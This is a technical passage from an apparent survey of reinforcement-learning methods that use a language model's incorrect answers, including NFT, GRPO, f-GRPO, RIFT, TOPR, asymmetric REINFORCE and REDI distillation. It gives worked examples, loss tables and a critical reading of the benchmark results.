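The implicit negative policy needs no second network, because π_old's probabilities are already known from sampling and the group's share of correct answers estimates p. NFT fits this policy to the incorrect answers by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Because π has a minus sign in the formula, making an incorrect answer more likely under the negative policy makes it less likely under π.

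Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, training on the incorrect answers alone leads to π = π₊. Maximum likelihood makes the implicit policy equal to π₋, and the mixture formula then holds only if π = π₊.

The proof requires the implicit policy to be a valid distribution, and the incorrect answers cannot enforce that by themselves. In the example, the loss on C and D is lowest whenever π gives both of them zero probability. A policy that always answers A does this too, although it would make the implicit policy's probability for A equal to (0.2 − 0.3)/0.7, or −0.14. So the incorrect answers determine what to avoid, and the split between A and B has to come from the correct ones. The full NFT loss includes both:

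- for a correct answer, −log ρ
- for an incorrect answer, −log( (1 − pρ) / (1 − p) )

where ρ is again π/π_old. The same formula extends to rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests a program passes, if each answer counts as partly correct and partly incorrect.

### A penalty that fades

The NFT loss on an incorrect answer has a lower bound, unlike a direct penalty on the answer's log-likelihood. As the answer's probability goes to zero, the ratio inside the logarithm rises to at most 1/(1 − p). In the example, this maximum is 1/0.7, so the loss cannot fall below −0.36. The table gives the values for answer D.

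| Probability of D | ρ | Direct penalty, log ρ | NFT loss | Strength of NFT's push on log π(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 9.00 |
| 0.667 | 3.33 | 1.20 | ∞ | ∞ |

The direct penalty pushes with a strength of 1 no matter how unlikely the answer has become. NFT's push shrinks to zero as the answer becomes less likely, which removes much of the risk of squeezing.

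In the other direction, the loss grows without bound as ρ approaches 1/p. A policy equal to π₊ could never give an answer more than 1/p times its old probability, even if all the samples of that answer were correct. For D, this limit is a probability of 0.667. For C, it would be a probability of 1.67, which is impossible, so the loss on C never exceeds 0.56.

In practice, NFT applies the loss to each token separately, since the probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length and makes the gradients noisy. This is a simplification, because the mixture formula for a single token needs the success rate from that point in the answer onwards, while NFT uses the question's overall success rate for every token.

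Also, the logarithm is undefined when ρ exceeds 1/p, so Chen and colleagues put a floor under the ratio (1 − pρ)/(1 − p) and let the gradient pass through it. A floor near zero allows very strong penalties on incorrect answers that have become more likely, which made results worse. Their default floor of 1 removes the steep part of the loss, so the penalty's weight in the gradient of ρ never exceeds its value at the start of the batch.

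### Where NFT and GRPO agree

At the first update on a batch, NFT and GRPO have the same gradient, apart from GRPO's KL term. Differentiating the two NFT losses gives

- for a correct answer, −(1/ρ) · ∇ρ
- for an incorrect answer, +( p / (1 − pρ) ) · ∇ρ

At ρ = 1 the coefficient is −1 for correct answers and p/(1 − p) for incorrect ones, which is 0.43 in the example. NFT also multiplies both by a weight for the question. If that weight is √((1 − p)/p), here 1.53, then minimising the loss raises the probability of correct answers with a weight of 1.53 and lowers that of incorrect ones with a weight of 0.65, which are the GRPO advantages. A question weight of 1 − p instead gives 0.7 and 0.3, the weights of Dr. GRPO.

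Chen and colleagues see this as a partial justification for GRPO's normalised advantages, which began as an empirical technique. The derivation supports subtracting the mean, because it fixes how large the penalty must be relative to the reward, but not dividing by the standard deviation, which enters only through a question weight chosen to match GRPO.

Once the policy has changed, the two methods weight the gradient of ρ differently. The table uses p = 0.3 and sets GRPO's clip at 0.2.

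| ρ | Correct: GRPO | Correct: NFT | Incorrect: GRPO | Incorrect: NFT, floor 1 | Incorrect: NFT, floor near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 3.06 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.02 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −4.58 |

GRPO stops updating on an answer once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, while NFT continues with smaller updates. NFT also makes larger updates than GRPO on a correct answer whose probability has fallen.

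### What NFT gained from the incorrect answers

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics questions with integer answers. In each round, they sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions and used them for 16 updates. The table gives the average score over six mathematics tests.

| Training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Positive-only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
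| DPO, repeated on new samples | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 49.8 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

The DPO entry is a version that handles all 16 answers at once, and it was unstable until the researchers added a fine-tuning term.

Chen and colleagues point out that training on the correct answers alone produced about 80% of the best gain at 32B. They also argue that incorrect answers matter more for larger models, since NFT's lead over positive-only training was 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B. But the total gain was also larger at 32B, and the share of NFT's gain that positive-only training achieved fell only from 83% to 78%. The smaller model had already been specialised for mathematics and wrote shorter answers, so size was not the only difference between the two.

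Some of NFT's lead over positive-only training probably comes from how it weighted questions rather than from the incorrect answers. NFT gave harder questions more weight, while the positive-only runs weighted all questions equally. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that extra weight on hard questions improved results.

DAPO is the fairest comparison for the loss, because NFT copied most of its settings, including replacing groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. NFT finished half a point ahead with the 7B model and 0.7 points behind with the 32B model, which is effectively a tie. The GRPO runs did not replace those groups, though they had more rounds of sampling to equalise training time. NFT's lead over GRPO is therefore weak evidence that its loss is better.

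Entropy fell during positive-only training at both model sizes and rose with NFT and DAPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helps explain NFT's better scores. The theoretical argument that the two kinds of training have the same expected direction applies only to the first of the 16 updates in each round, so it does not rule out a difference in entropy.

The 80% figure also depends on drawing new correct answers every round. Chaudhry's positive-only runs sampled once from the starting model, and the best run answered 69.6% of test puzzles correctly, up from 67.3% before training. GRPO reached 74% to 79%. On one set of prompts, three rounds of fresh samples closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. Training on incorrect answers could explain the rest, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, used a higher learning rate and drew more answers.

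### f-GRPO: a divergence between better and worse answers

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar et al.) applies the general divergence loss without preference data by treating answers that score above the group's average reward as preferred and those below it as rejected.

Each answer then needs a weight, because the samples follow the old policy rather than either of the two distributions. For an answer above the average, the weight is

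w₊(i) = ( exp(r_i) / π_old(y_i) ) / Σ ( exp(r_j) / π_old(y_j) ), with j running over the whole group

The weight w₊ is a softmax of the reward minus the log-likelihood, and w₋ uses exp(−r) in place of exp(r). The method sets w₊ to zero for answers below the average and w₋ to zero for those above it.

Suppose a group contains A, C, C and D. Then A has a weight of 0.60 on the preferred side, while on the rejected side each C has 0.18 and D has 0.46. Dividing by π_old offsets how often the policy produces each answer, so one sample of D counts about two and a half times as much as one sample of C. GRPO would give all three incorrect answers the same penalty.

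The loss for the group is

( (1 + 1/β) / G ) · [ −Σ A_i · w₊(i) · g(r̂_i) + Σ |A_i| · w₋(i) · f\*( g(r̂_i) ) ]

where the first sum covers the answers above the average and the second those below it. As before, r̂ is the implicit reward, f\* the conjugate of f and g the link. The divergence by itself would use only the sign of each advantage. Haldar and colleagues put the size back in so that an answer far from the average has more influence, and the factor 1 + 1/β compensates for the β inside r̂.

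The weights could cause two problems. First, they penalize rare mistakes like D more heavily, which mostly benefits C. Second, the log-likelihoods of whole texts can differ by far more than the rewards, which differ by at most 1. If one answer's log-likelihood is 50 below the others', that answer gets almost all the weight in both softmaxes, the truncation then keeps it on only one side, and the rest of the group hardly counts. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens would reduce this second problem, but the published formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer.

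### How different are the end points?

Haldar and colleagues claim a theoretical advantage over GRPO. If each round of training minimises its loss exactly, f-GRPO gives probability only to answers with above-average rewards. The average then rises every round until only the best answers remain. GRPO's exact solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( A(y)/β )

which leaves some probability on every answer.

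The result assumes infinitely large groups, exact minimisation over all possible policies, and a link function that makes the best reward infinite for answers found only on the preferred side. The comparison is with unclipped GRPO. The experiments used groups of four and trained a small set of added parameters for a limited number of gradient steps.

Even under these assumptions, the difference is tiny at the β of 0.1 that Haldar and colleagues used. In the example, the advantages of correct and incorrect answers differ by 2.18, so one exact round of GRPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^21.8, or about 3 billion. The total probability of incorrect answers is then less than one in a billion.

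Mroueh's formula for the success rate shows what happens with a stronger penalty:

p_new = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp( −1 / (β√(p(1 − p))) ) )

With β = 1, the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.79, 0.83 and 0.86 in the first three rounds and passes 0.999 in the ninth. As it nears 1, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow, which weakens the KL penalty relative to them. With β = 2, the success rate settles at 0.54. The claimed difference is therefore real for strong penalties but hardly applies at the settings used in the experiments.

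The theorem also shares a problem with the general divergence loss, because its proof doesn't require probabilities to sum to 1. Under the theorem, A and B keep their original ratio, with 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. But minimising the KL version over probabilities that do sum to 1 gives 0.5 to each, because the weights cancel the old policy's preference for A. This equal split would be a more interesting advantage over GRPO than the one in the theorem, because it would protect rare correct answers.

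### f-GRPO on mathematics

Haldar and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on GSM8K and two harder problem sets, LIMR and OpenRS. They tested each trained model on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025, with 16 samples per problem. They then ranked the untrained model, GRPO and six versions of f-GRPO from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) on each test and averaged the five ranks. The untrained model always came eighth.

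| Training set and model | GRPO | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | KL | Pearson χ² | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR, 1.5B | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| LIMR, 7B | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| OpenRS, 1.5B | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
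| OpenRS, 7B | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of the 36 comparisons. It tied once, with the Pearson divergence, and ranked lower in five: with KL in both GSM8K settings, with total variation for the smaller model on GSM8K and the larger one on LIMR, and with reverse KL for the smaller model on OpenRS. The paper also averages the test scores after rescaling each test's scores to a range of 0 to 100, and by that measure f-GRPO is behind GRPO in 10 of the 36 comparisons.

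The ranks don't show how small the differences in score are. Jensen-Shannon was the most consistent version, but its average score over the five tests was only 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO's. For the 7B model trained on GSM8K, reverse KL even has a better average rank than GRPO (3.8 against 4.4) but a lower average score (49.4 against 49.7).

The AIME tests count for two-fifths of each average rank, although each test has only 30 problems. With 16 samples per problem, one more correct sample raises the score by 0.2 points. Pearson's best AIME result, 10.4 against GRPO's 8.5 for the smaller model trained on LIMR, comes from nine extra correct samples out of 480. Sampling alone could give that difference a standard error as large as 1.9 points, about the size of the difference.

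The f-GRPO tables also give only one score per method and setting, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs. In Chaudhry's experiments, GRPO scores varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.9 points, and evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. All six versions in a setting are compared with the same GRPO result, so the 36 comparisons use only six independent baselines. If one GRPO run scored low by chance, all six versions in that setting would look better.

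Still, if the seven trained methods were equally good, each would have an expected rank of 4, whereas GRPO's rank averaged 4.9 over the six settings and was never better than 4.0. This is modest evidence that f-GRPO trains slightly better than GRPO at this scale. The evidence is too weak to choose between the divergences, and Haldar and colleagues say that finding the best one was not their aim.

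## Keeping the negative term from destabilising training

The most direct way to use a wrong answer is to fine-tune on it with a negative weight, but this can ruin a model. To prevent this, GRPO limits its penalty on wrong answers with a clip, and NFT does so with a floor in its loss.

### A loss with no minimum

Suppose each sampled answer has a reward r, positive if it is correct and negative if it is wrong, and training multiplies the fine-tuning loss by that reward:

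L = −E[ r · log π(y) ]

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loss has no minimum if the data contain a wrong answer. Such an answer contributes −r log π(y), whose slope with respect to π(y) is −r/π(y). As π(y) goes to zero, the slope grows without limit and the loss falls towards minus infinity. The table shows this for the wrong answer D with r = −1.

| Probability of D | Plain loss | Slope with respect to probability | Plain loss: push on D's logit | Linear loss: push on D's logit |
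|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (start) | −1.61 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The slope overstates the danger, because training changes probabilities only through the logits. The softmax multiplies the slope by π(1 − π), so the push on D's logit never exceeds 1. The real problem is that this push grows as D's probability falls towards zero.

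Liu and colleagues keep the logarithm for correct answers but replace log π with π for wrong ones:

L = −E₊[ r · log π(y) ] − E₋[ r · π(y) ]

where E₊ and E₋ average over correct and wrong answers. A wrong answer now contributes between 0 and |r|, and its push on the logit is |r|π(1 − π), shown in the last column. This push also fades at the other end. A wrong token with probability 0.99 gets the same small push as one with probability 0.01, although Liu and colleagues want confident mistakes to get a strong correction. The older unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − π), has a push of π, which is strong for confident mistakes and weak for rare ones. They rejected it because the loss itself goes to infinity as π approaches 1, which in their experience often made training diverge.

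The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but it only works if applied token by token, which is how Liu and colleagues discuss it. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability below one in a billion, so a penalty proportional to that total would be practically zero.

The RIFT experiments used eight sampled answers to each of 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, a set of competition problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers received −0.2. The table gives the average accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

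| Model and training problems | Before | Positive-only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

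RIFT scores highest in every row, usually by two to four points over positive-only training. The 11-point lead in the first row looks unreliable, since the same model did ten points better with positive-only training on the other problem set. The paper also reports a 19-point lead in pass@8 for that row, but the positive-only scores behind it match another model's average accuracies on all seven tests, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

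The baselines had other disadvantages. Positive-only training used a learning rate five times RIFT's. The DPO runs paired each sampled answer with the dataset's own solution. When the sampled answer was correct, they treated the dataset's solution as the rejected one, and so penalised sound reasoning. KTO, whose loss is also bounded, reached 35.8 in the first setting, close to RIFT's 37.0. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 made no difference beyond the variation between runs, which suggests that the initial size of the penalty matters little when the penalty fades by itself.

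### Why old answers are more dangerous

Training on fresh samples stops penalising a mistake once the model stops making it, but training on a fixed file of answers keeps penalising it. Suppose the policy in the four-answer example has learned to answer A almost every time, but training still uses a file of answers from the starting policy, half of which are C. With rewards of 1 and −1, each average update of size 1 still lowers C's logit by 0.5, even though C's probability is already close to zero.

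The endless push on C's logit damages text unrelated to C, because the network uses the same parameters to produce all the logits. It would be harmless if each logit were an independent parameter. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) saw this damage in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* when they trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K problems, using answers the model had written before training began. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 improved the model at first, then ruined it. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase meant to introduce the final answer.

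Some staleness is hard to avoid. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) points out that running code or waiting for human feedback can take minutes or hours, and that a strictly on-policy method must discard each answer after one update.

### Tapering the penalty

The standard correction for old data is importance sampling. If μ is the policy that generated the answers, each update is weighted by ρ = π(y)/μ(y), so answers that the current policy rarely gives have little effect. This restores the on-policy gradient on average, but ρ is a product over all the tokens and can become very large. Importance sampling also gives almost no weight to correct answers that the model has become unlikely to generate, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

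Le Roux and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of answer differently. Their method, TOPR, follows the gradient

Σ₊ μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ₋ μ(y) · min(ρ, 1) · r(y) ∇log π(y)

where Σ₊ runs over correct answers and Σ₋ over wrong ones. Several familiar methods differ from it only in the two weights:

| Method | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only training | 1 | 0 |
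| Plain REINFORCE on old data | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | ρ | ρ |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(ρ, 1) | min(ρ, 1) |
| TOPR | 1 | min(ρ, 1) |

If D's probability started at 0.20 and has fallen to 0.02, its penalty has a tenth of its original weight. For a wrong answer that has become less likely, the TOPR objective is proportional to π/μ, so it is linear in the probability, like RIFT's loss. Dividing by μ gives the penalty on every wrong answer its full weight at the start, however long or improbable the answer is. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded if the weight on wrong answers can fall to zero. Any positive lower limit on that weight makes the objective unbounded.

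The taper acts quickly on long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 2% less likely, ρ falls to 0.018 and the penalty almost disappears.

On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving after REINFORCE had collapsed and PPO had stalled. It finished well above DPO and did substantially better than positive-only training, which was stable. Full importance sampling performed as well as TOPR under the default settings, which cap the size of each update. When the researchers loosened that cap and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, TOPR still improved the model, but full importance sampling increased the share of bad solutions from 12% before training to 31%. TOPR's truncation thus seems to make training more robust without raising the best achievable score.

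Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between correct and wrong answers, by choosing the data and by subtracting a baseline from the rewards. TOPR worked best when correct answers had 10–20% of the total weight, and accuracy dropped markedly when their share rose above 50%. In a later experiment they drew 64 solutions per problem, kept the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

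### Shifting the baseline

Arnal and colleagues leave out importance weights and change only the baseline V:

maximise E[ (r(y) − V) · log π(y) ], with y sampled from μ

With rewards of 0 and 1, V = 0 is positive-only training. The baseline doesn't affect the expected update on fresh samples, but on old ones it determines where training ends up. Let r̄ be the old policy's average reward. With free logits, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

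μ(y)(r(y) − V) − (r̄ − V) · π(y)

If V is below r̄, the second term pushes an answer's logit down more strongly as the answer becomes more likely. At V = r̄ this term vanishes and each logit keeps changing at a constant rate, so the answer with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) ends up with all the probability. If V is above r̄, the second term pushes an answer's logit up more strongly as the answer becomes more likely.

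Arnal and colleagues prove that for V below r̄, training converges to

π\*(y) = max( 0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ ) / (r̄ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, r̄ is 0.3 and the formula gives:

| Baseline V | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
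| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 (average reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline V is below the old policy's average reward r̄, the new policy's average reward is never lower than the old one's. If developers then resample from the new policy and repeat the training, the reward converges, and it reaches the maximum if V is low enough. When V is at or above r̄, there is no such guarantee, and the first round usually leaves the policy with a single answer, so later rounds have no alternatives to choose from.

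This result qualifies the theorem in *RIFT*. At V = 0.1 the objective still has negative weights on C and D and is unbounded, yet the policy settles at a sensible distribution. C's logit keeps falling, but its probability just approaches zero. An unbounded loss is therefore not enough to ruin a policy with free logits. The additional damage in a real model must come from shared parameters.

In a simulation with 100 possible answers and an average reward of 0.54, many answers remained whenever the baseline V was below 0.54, and only one remained when it was above. No single round achieved a reward above about 0.89, although the best answer had a reward of 0.999. After 40 rounds, baselines just under the threshold (0.525 and 0.54) gave lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

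The threshold appeared in language models too. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with rewards of 1 and −1, sampling eight answers per problem from a policy they replaced only every 250 steps. They set V to each group's average reward plus a shift δV. Training accuracy improved as δV rose from −0.5 towards zero, and test accuracy improved slightly. At δV = 0 both collapsed near the end of the run, and with larger shifts they collapsed sooner. When they repeated the experiment with seven runs per setting, all seven collapsed at δV = 0, while training was stable at −0.1. Qwen2.5-3B behaved similarly.

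In the example, a small shift of −0.1 changes the weight on a correct answer from 1.4 to 1.5 and on a wrong one from −0.6 to −0.5. On the table's scale of 0 to 1, it corresponds to V = 0.25, where B has already disappeared. So the recommended setting doesn't protect every correct answer if training runs to its limit before resampling.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains the shift as ordinary REINFORCE plus the term |δV| · E[log π(y)], which is supervised fine-tuning on all of the older policy's answers, including the wrong ones. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise describes this term as keeping the policy near the answers its data cover.

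It is less certain that the shifted baseline outperforms GRPO than that it makes training more stable. Arnal and colleagues found their method faster and more accurate on stale data but called for further tests. Separately, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports average scores on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model of 48.4 for the shifted baseline and 46.4 for GRPO. The shifted baseline scored nine points higher than GRPO on MATH but four or five points lower on two competition tests.

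Arnal and colleagues' advice appears to contradict the TOPR experiments. With δV = −0.1, correct answers have 56% of the total weight in the example, far above the 10–20% that worked well for TOPR. This is probably because TOPR already reduces the penalty on answers the model has stopped giving, so it can train on many wrong answers without becoming unstable. Without that reduction, the baseline alone has to prevent instability.

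### Collapse with fresh samples

Training on fresh samples stops penalising a wrong answer once the model no longer produces it, but still penalises sound text that keeps appearing in wrong answers. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. These training runs often collapse, which Deng and colleagues attribute to lazy likelihood displacement, in which the probability of correct answers barely rises, or even falls, during training meant to raise it. This resembles the displacement seen with DPO, but here it reinforces itself.

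In Deng and colleagues' main example, the likelihood of correct answers stayed flat at first while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. To check that single updates were responsible, they took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied one GRPO update per question. Around steps 120 to 140, the update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

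They identify two triggers. First, wrong answers contain unlikely tokens, which have larger gradients. This is partly because search results don't resemble the model's own writing and make it less sure of what to write next. Second, wrong answers often begin well. By step 140, about 60% of them started with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, and the penalty fell on that search too. Both effects grow as the likelihood of all answers declines.

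Counting rewards alone would not predict this, because good searches also earn credit from the correct answers that begin with them. That credit can be too small because the unlikely text in wrong answers produces larger gradients, and two searches can find the same documents using different words.

The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a search or reply has become less likely overall, and applies it only to the tokens that caused the drop. It prevented the collapse and, compared with plain GRPO, raised average scores on seven question-answering tests by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse rather than from better learning.

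*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* describes a different failure, caused by deliberately reducing the weight on correct answers. Dividing their advantages by 10 raised entropy and improved pass@k, but made some runs collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to confident wrong answers displacing correct ones. If the batch in the example contains A, B, D and D, an ordinary GRPO step of size 1 raises the share of correct answers from 0.30 to 0.38 and leaves the wrong answer C at 0.50. With the correct answers' advantages divided by 10, the correct share stays at 0.30 and C rises to 0.57, although it was not in the batch. The paper proposes adjusting the weight on correct answers during training instead of keeping it low throughout. Weighted REINFORCE, which *AGPO* (2026) writes as a reward of λ for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, keeps the same kind of imbalance fixed.

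Rising entropy is a common warning sign of collapse. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that entropy rose sharply whenever training collapsed, across four combinations of model and dataset with four updates per batch. They estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and discarded those that would raise it most. All four runs then stayed stable. When they also discarded updates that lowered entropy, training collapsed earlier, after about 250 steps instead of 500 in one case, so the benefit did not come simply from training less.

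The filter can also remove useful updates. By their formula, lowering C in the example raises entropy by 0.17, and lowering D reduces it by the same amount. At the stricter of their two thresholds, 0.1, the filter would discard the helpful penalty on C and keep the penalty on D, which is harmful at this step size.

### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it gives up |
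|---|---|---|
| Clipping (PPO, GRPO) | Repeated penalties on an answer that has already become less likely | Everything further that the answer could teach until the next sampling round |
| Tapering (TOPR) | Endless penalties on old mistakes, and very large importance weights | Most of the penalty on long wrong answers after small changes in their tokens |
| Baseline shift (asymmetric REINFORCE) | A total weight of zero or below, which drives the policy towards one answer | Part of the penalty on every mistake, including those the model still makes |
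| Down-weighting wrong answers | Penalties that overwhelm the correct answers | The same fraction of every penalty, while the loss stays unbounded |
| Bounded loss (RIFT) | A penalty that never fades | Most of the correction for very unlikely and very confident tokens |

These remedies can be combined. RIFT both bounds the loss and gives wrong answers a fifth of the weight of correct ones. REDI, a method for learning from a teacher model's failed answers, relies on giving wrong answers less weight. *ASymPO* (2026), a method for training on stale answers without their original probabilities, is meant to keep the total contribution of wrong answers to the loss comparable to that of correct ones.

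YSS and colleagues note that tighter clipping did not consistently make training more stable than looser clipping. Clipping stops the direct penalty on a sampled token, but updates on other tokens can still change that token's probability through shared parameters.

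## Distilling a teacher model with failed answers included

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one, the teacher. (BOND, by contrast, distils a model's own best-of-N answers into the same model.) In offline distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student fine-tunes on them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher only computes the probability it would have given each token. The reward for a token is

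R = log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. Averaged over the student's own tokens, R equals −KL(π ‖ π_T), so on-policy distillation minimises reverse KL to the teacher. Fine-tuning on everything the teacher writes minimises forward KL.

Developers usually discard the teacher's failures. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) describes the standard procedure as sampling new answers from the finished teacher and training the student only on the successful ones. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning samples this way.

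Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 to the four answers in the running example. The last three columns show the expected change in the student's logits after a small first step, divided by the step size.

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Reward R | Correct teacher answers only | All teacher answers | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | +0.55 | +0.40 | +0.34 |
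| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.50 | 0.15 | −1.20 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

On-policy distillation lowers the probability of the wrong answer C without a checker, because the student gives C more often than the teacher would. The methods differ more on long answers. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that a student trained on a teacher's correct traces makes small deviations that accumulate until it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

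### REDI: correct traces first, then both kinds

*Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the teacher's failed answers as well as its correct ones in offline distillation. The method, REDI (reinforcement distillation), uses mathematical reasoning traces from the public Open-R1 collection. The teacher generated traces for each problem until one was correct, which left many problems with both a failed trace and a correct one. A trace counted as correct only if a language-model judge and a checking program both accepted it, so some of the "failed" traces are probably correct.

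Training has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 78,000 correct traces.
2. Make one pass through 53,000 pairs of a correct trace w and a failed trace l, minimising

L = −log π(w)/|w| + α · log π(l)/|l|

where |w| and |l| are the lengths in tokens. Setting α to 0 gives positive-only training, and setting it to 1 weights both traces equally. The final model used α = 0.8.

The loss contains no reference policy and no σ. Xu and colleagues arrived at it by asking what happens to pairwise losses as β approaches zero. For small β, −log σ(β · margin) is close to log 2 − β · margin/2, a straight line, so the push on a pair no longer fades as the margin grows. They had noticed that a small β helped DPO at first and then ruined it. In three runs, they matched the size of the first updates by raising the learning rate as they lowered β:

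| β | Learning rate | Best accuracy on MATH-500 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | stable |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | collapsed |

Trace length helps explain this pattern. If the average log-likelihood per token in a 5,000-token trace shifts by 0.01, the margin changes by 50. At that margin, DPO's update has about 1% of its initial weight with β = 0.1, 76% with β = 0.01 and 98% with β = 0.001. A large β therefore ends training on a pair after a tiny change, while a very small β hardly limits training. In the run that collapsed, the likelihoods of both correct and failed traces dropped sharply, as in likelihood displacement.

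REDI puts no limit on how far the loss can push down the probability of failed traces, and relies on α to keep training stable. With traces of equal length, α = 0.8 gives the correct trace 1.25 times the weight of the failed one. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, that ratio is just inside the range where the correct answer gains probability and the wrong one loses it. The loss still has no minimum, so training also depends on stopping after one pass, with a learning rate that falls to zero.

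| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only, five passes | 80.4 | 21.9 | 57.5 | 27.5 | 41.5 | 45.8 |
| REDI | 83.1 | 28.1 | 62.4 | 28.8 | 45.2 | 49.5 |
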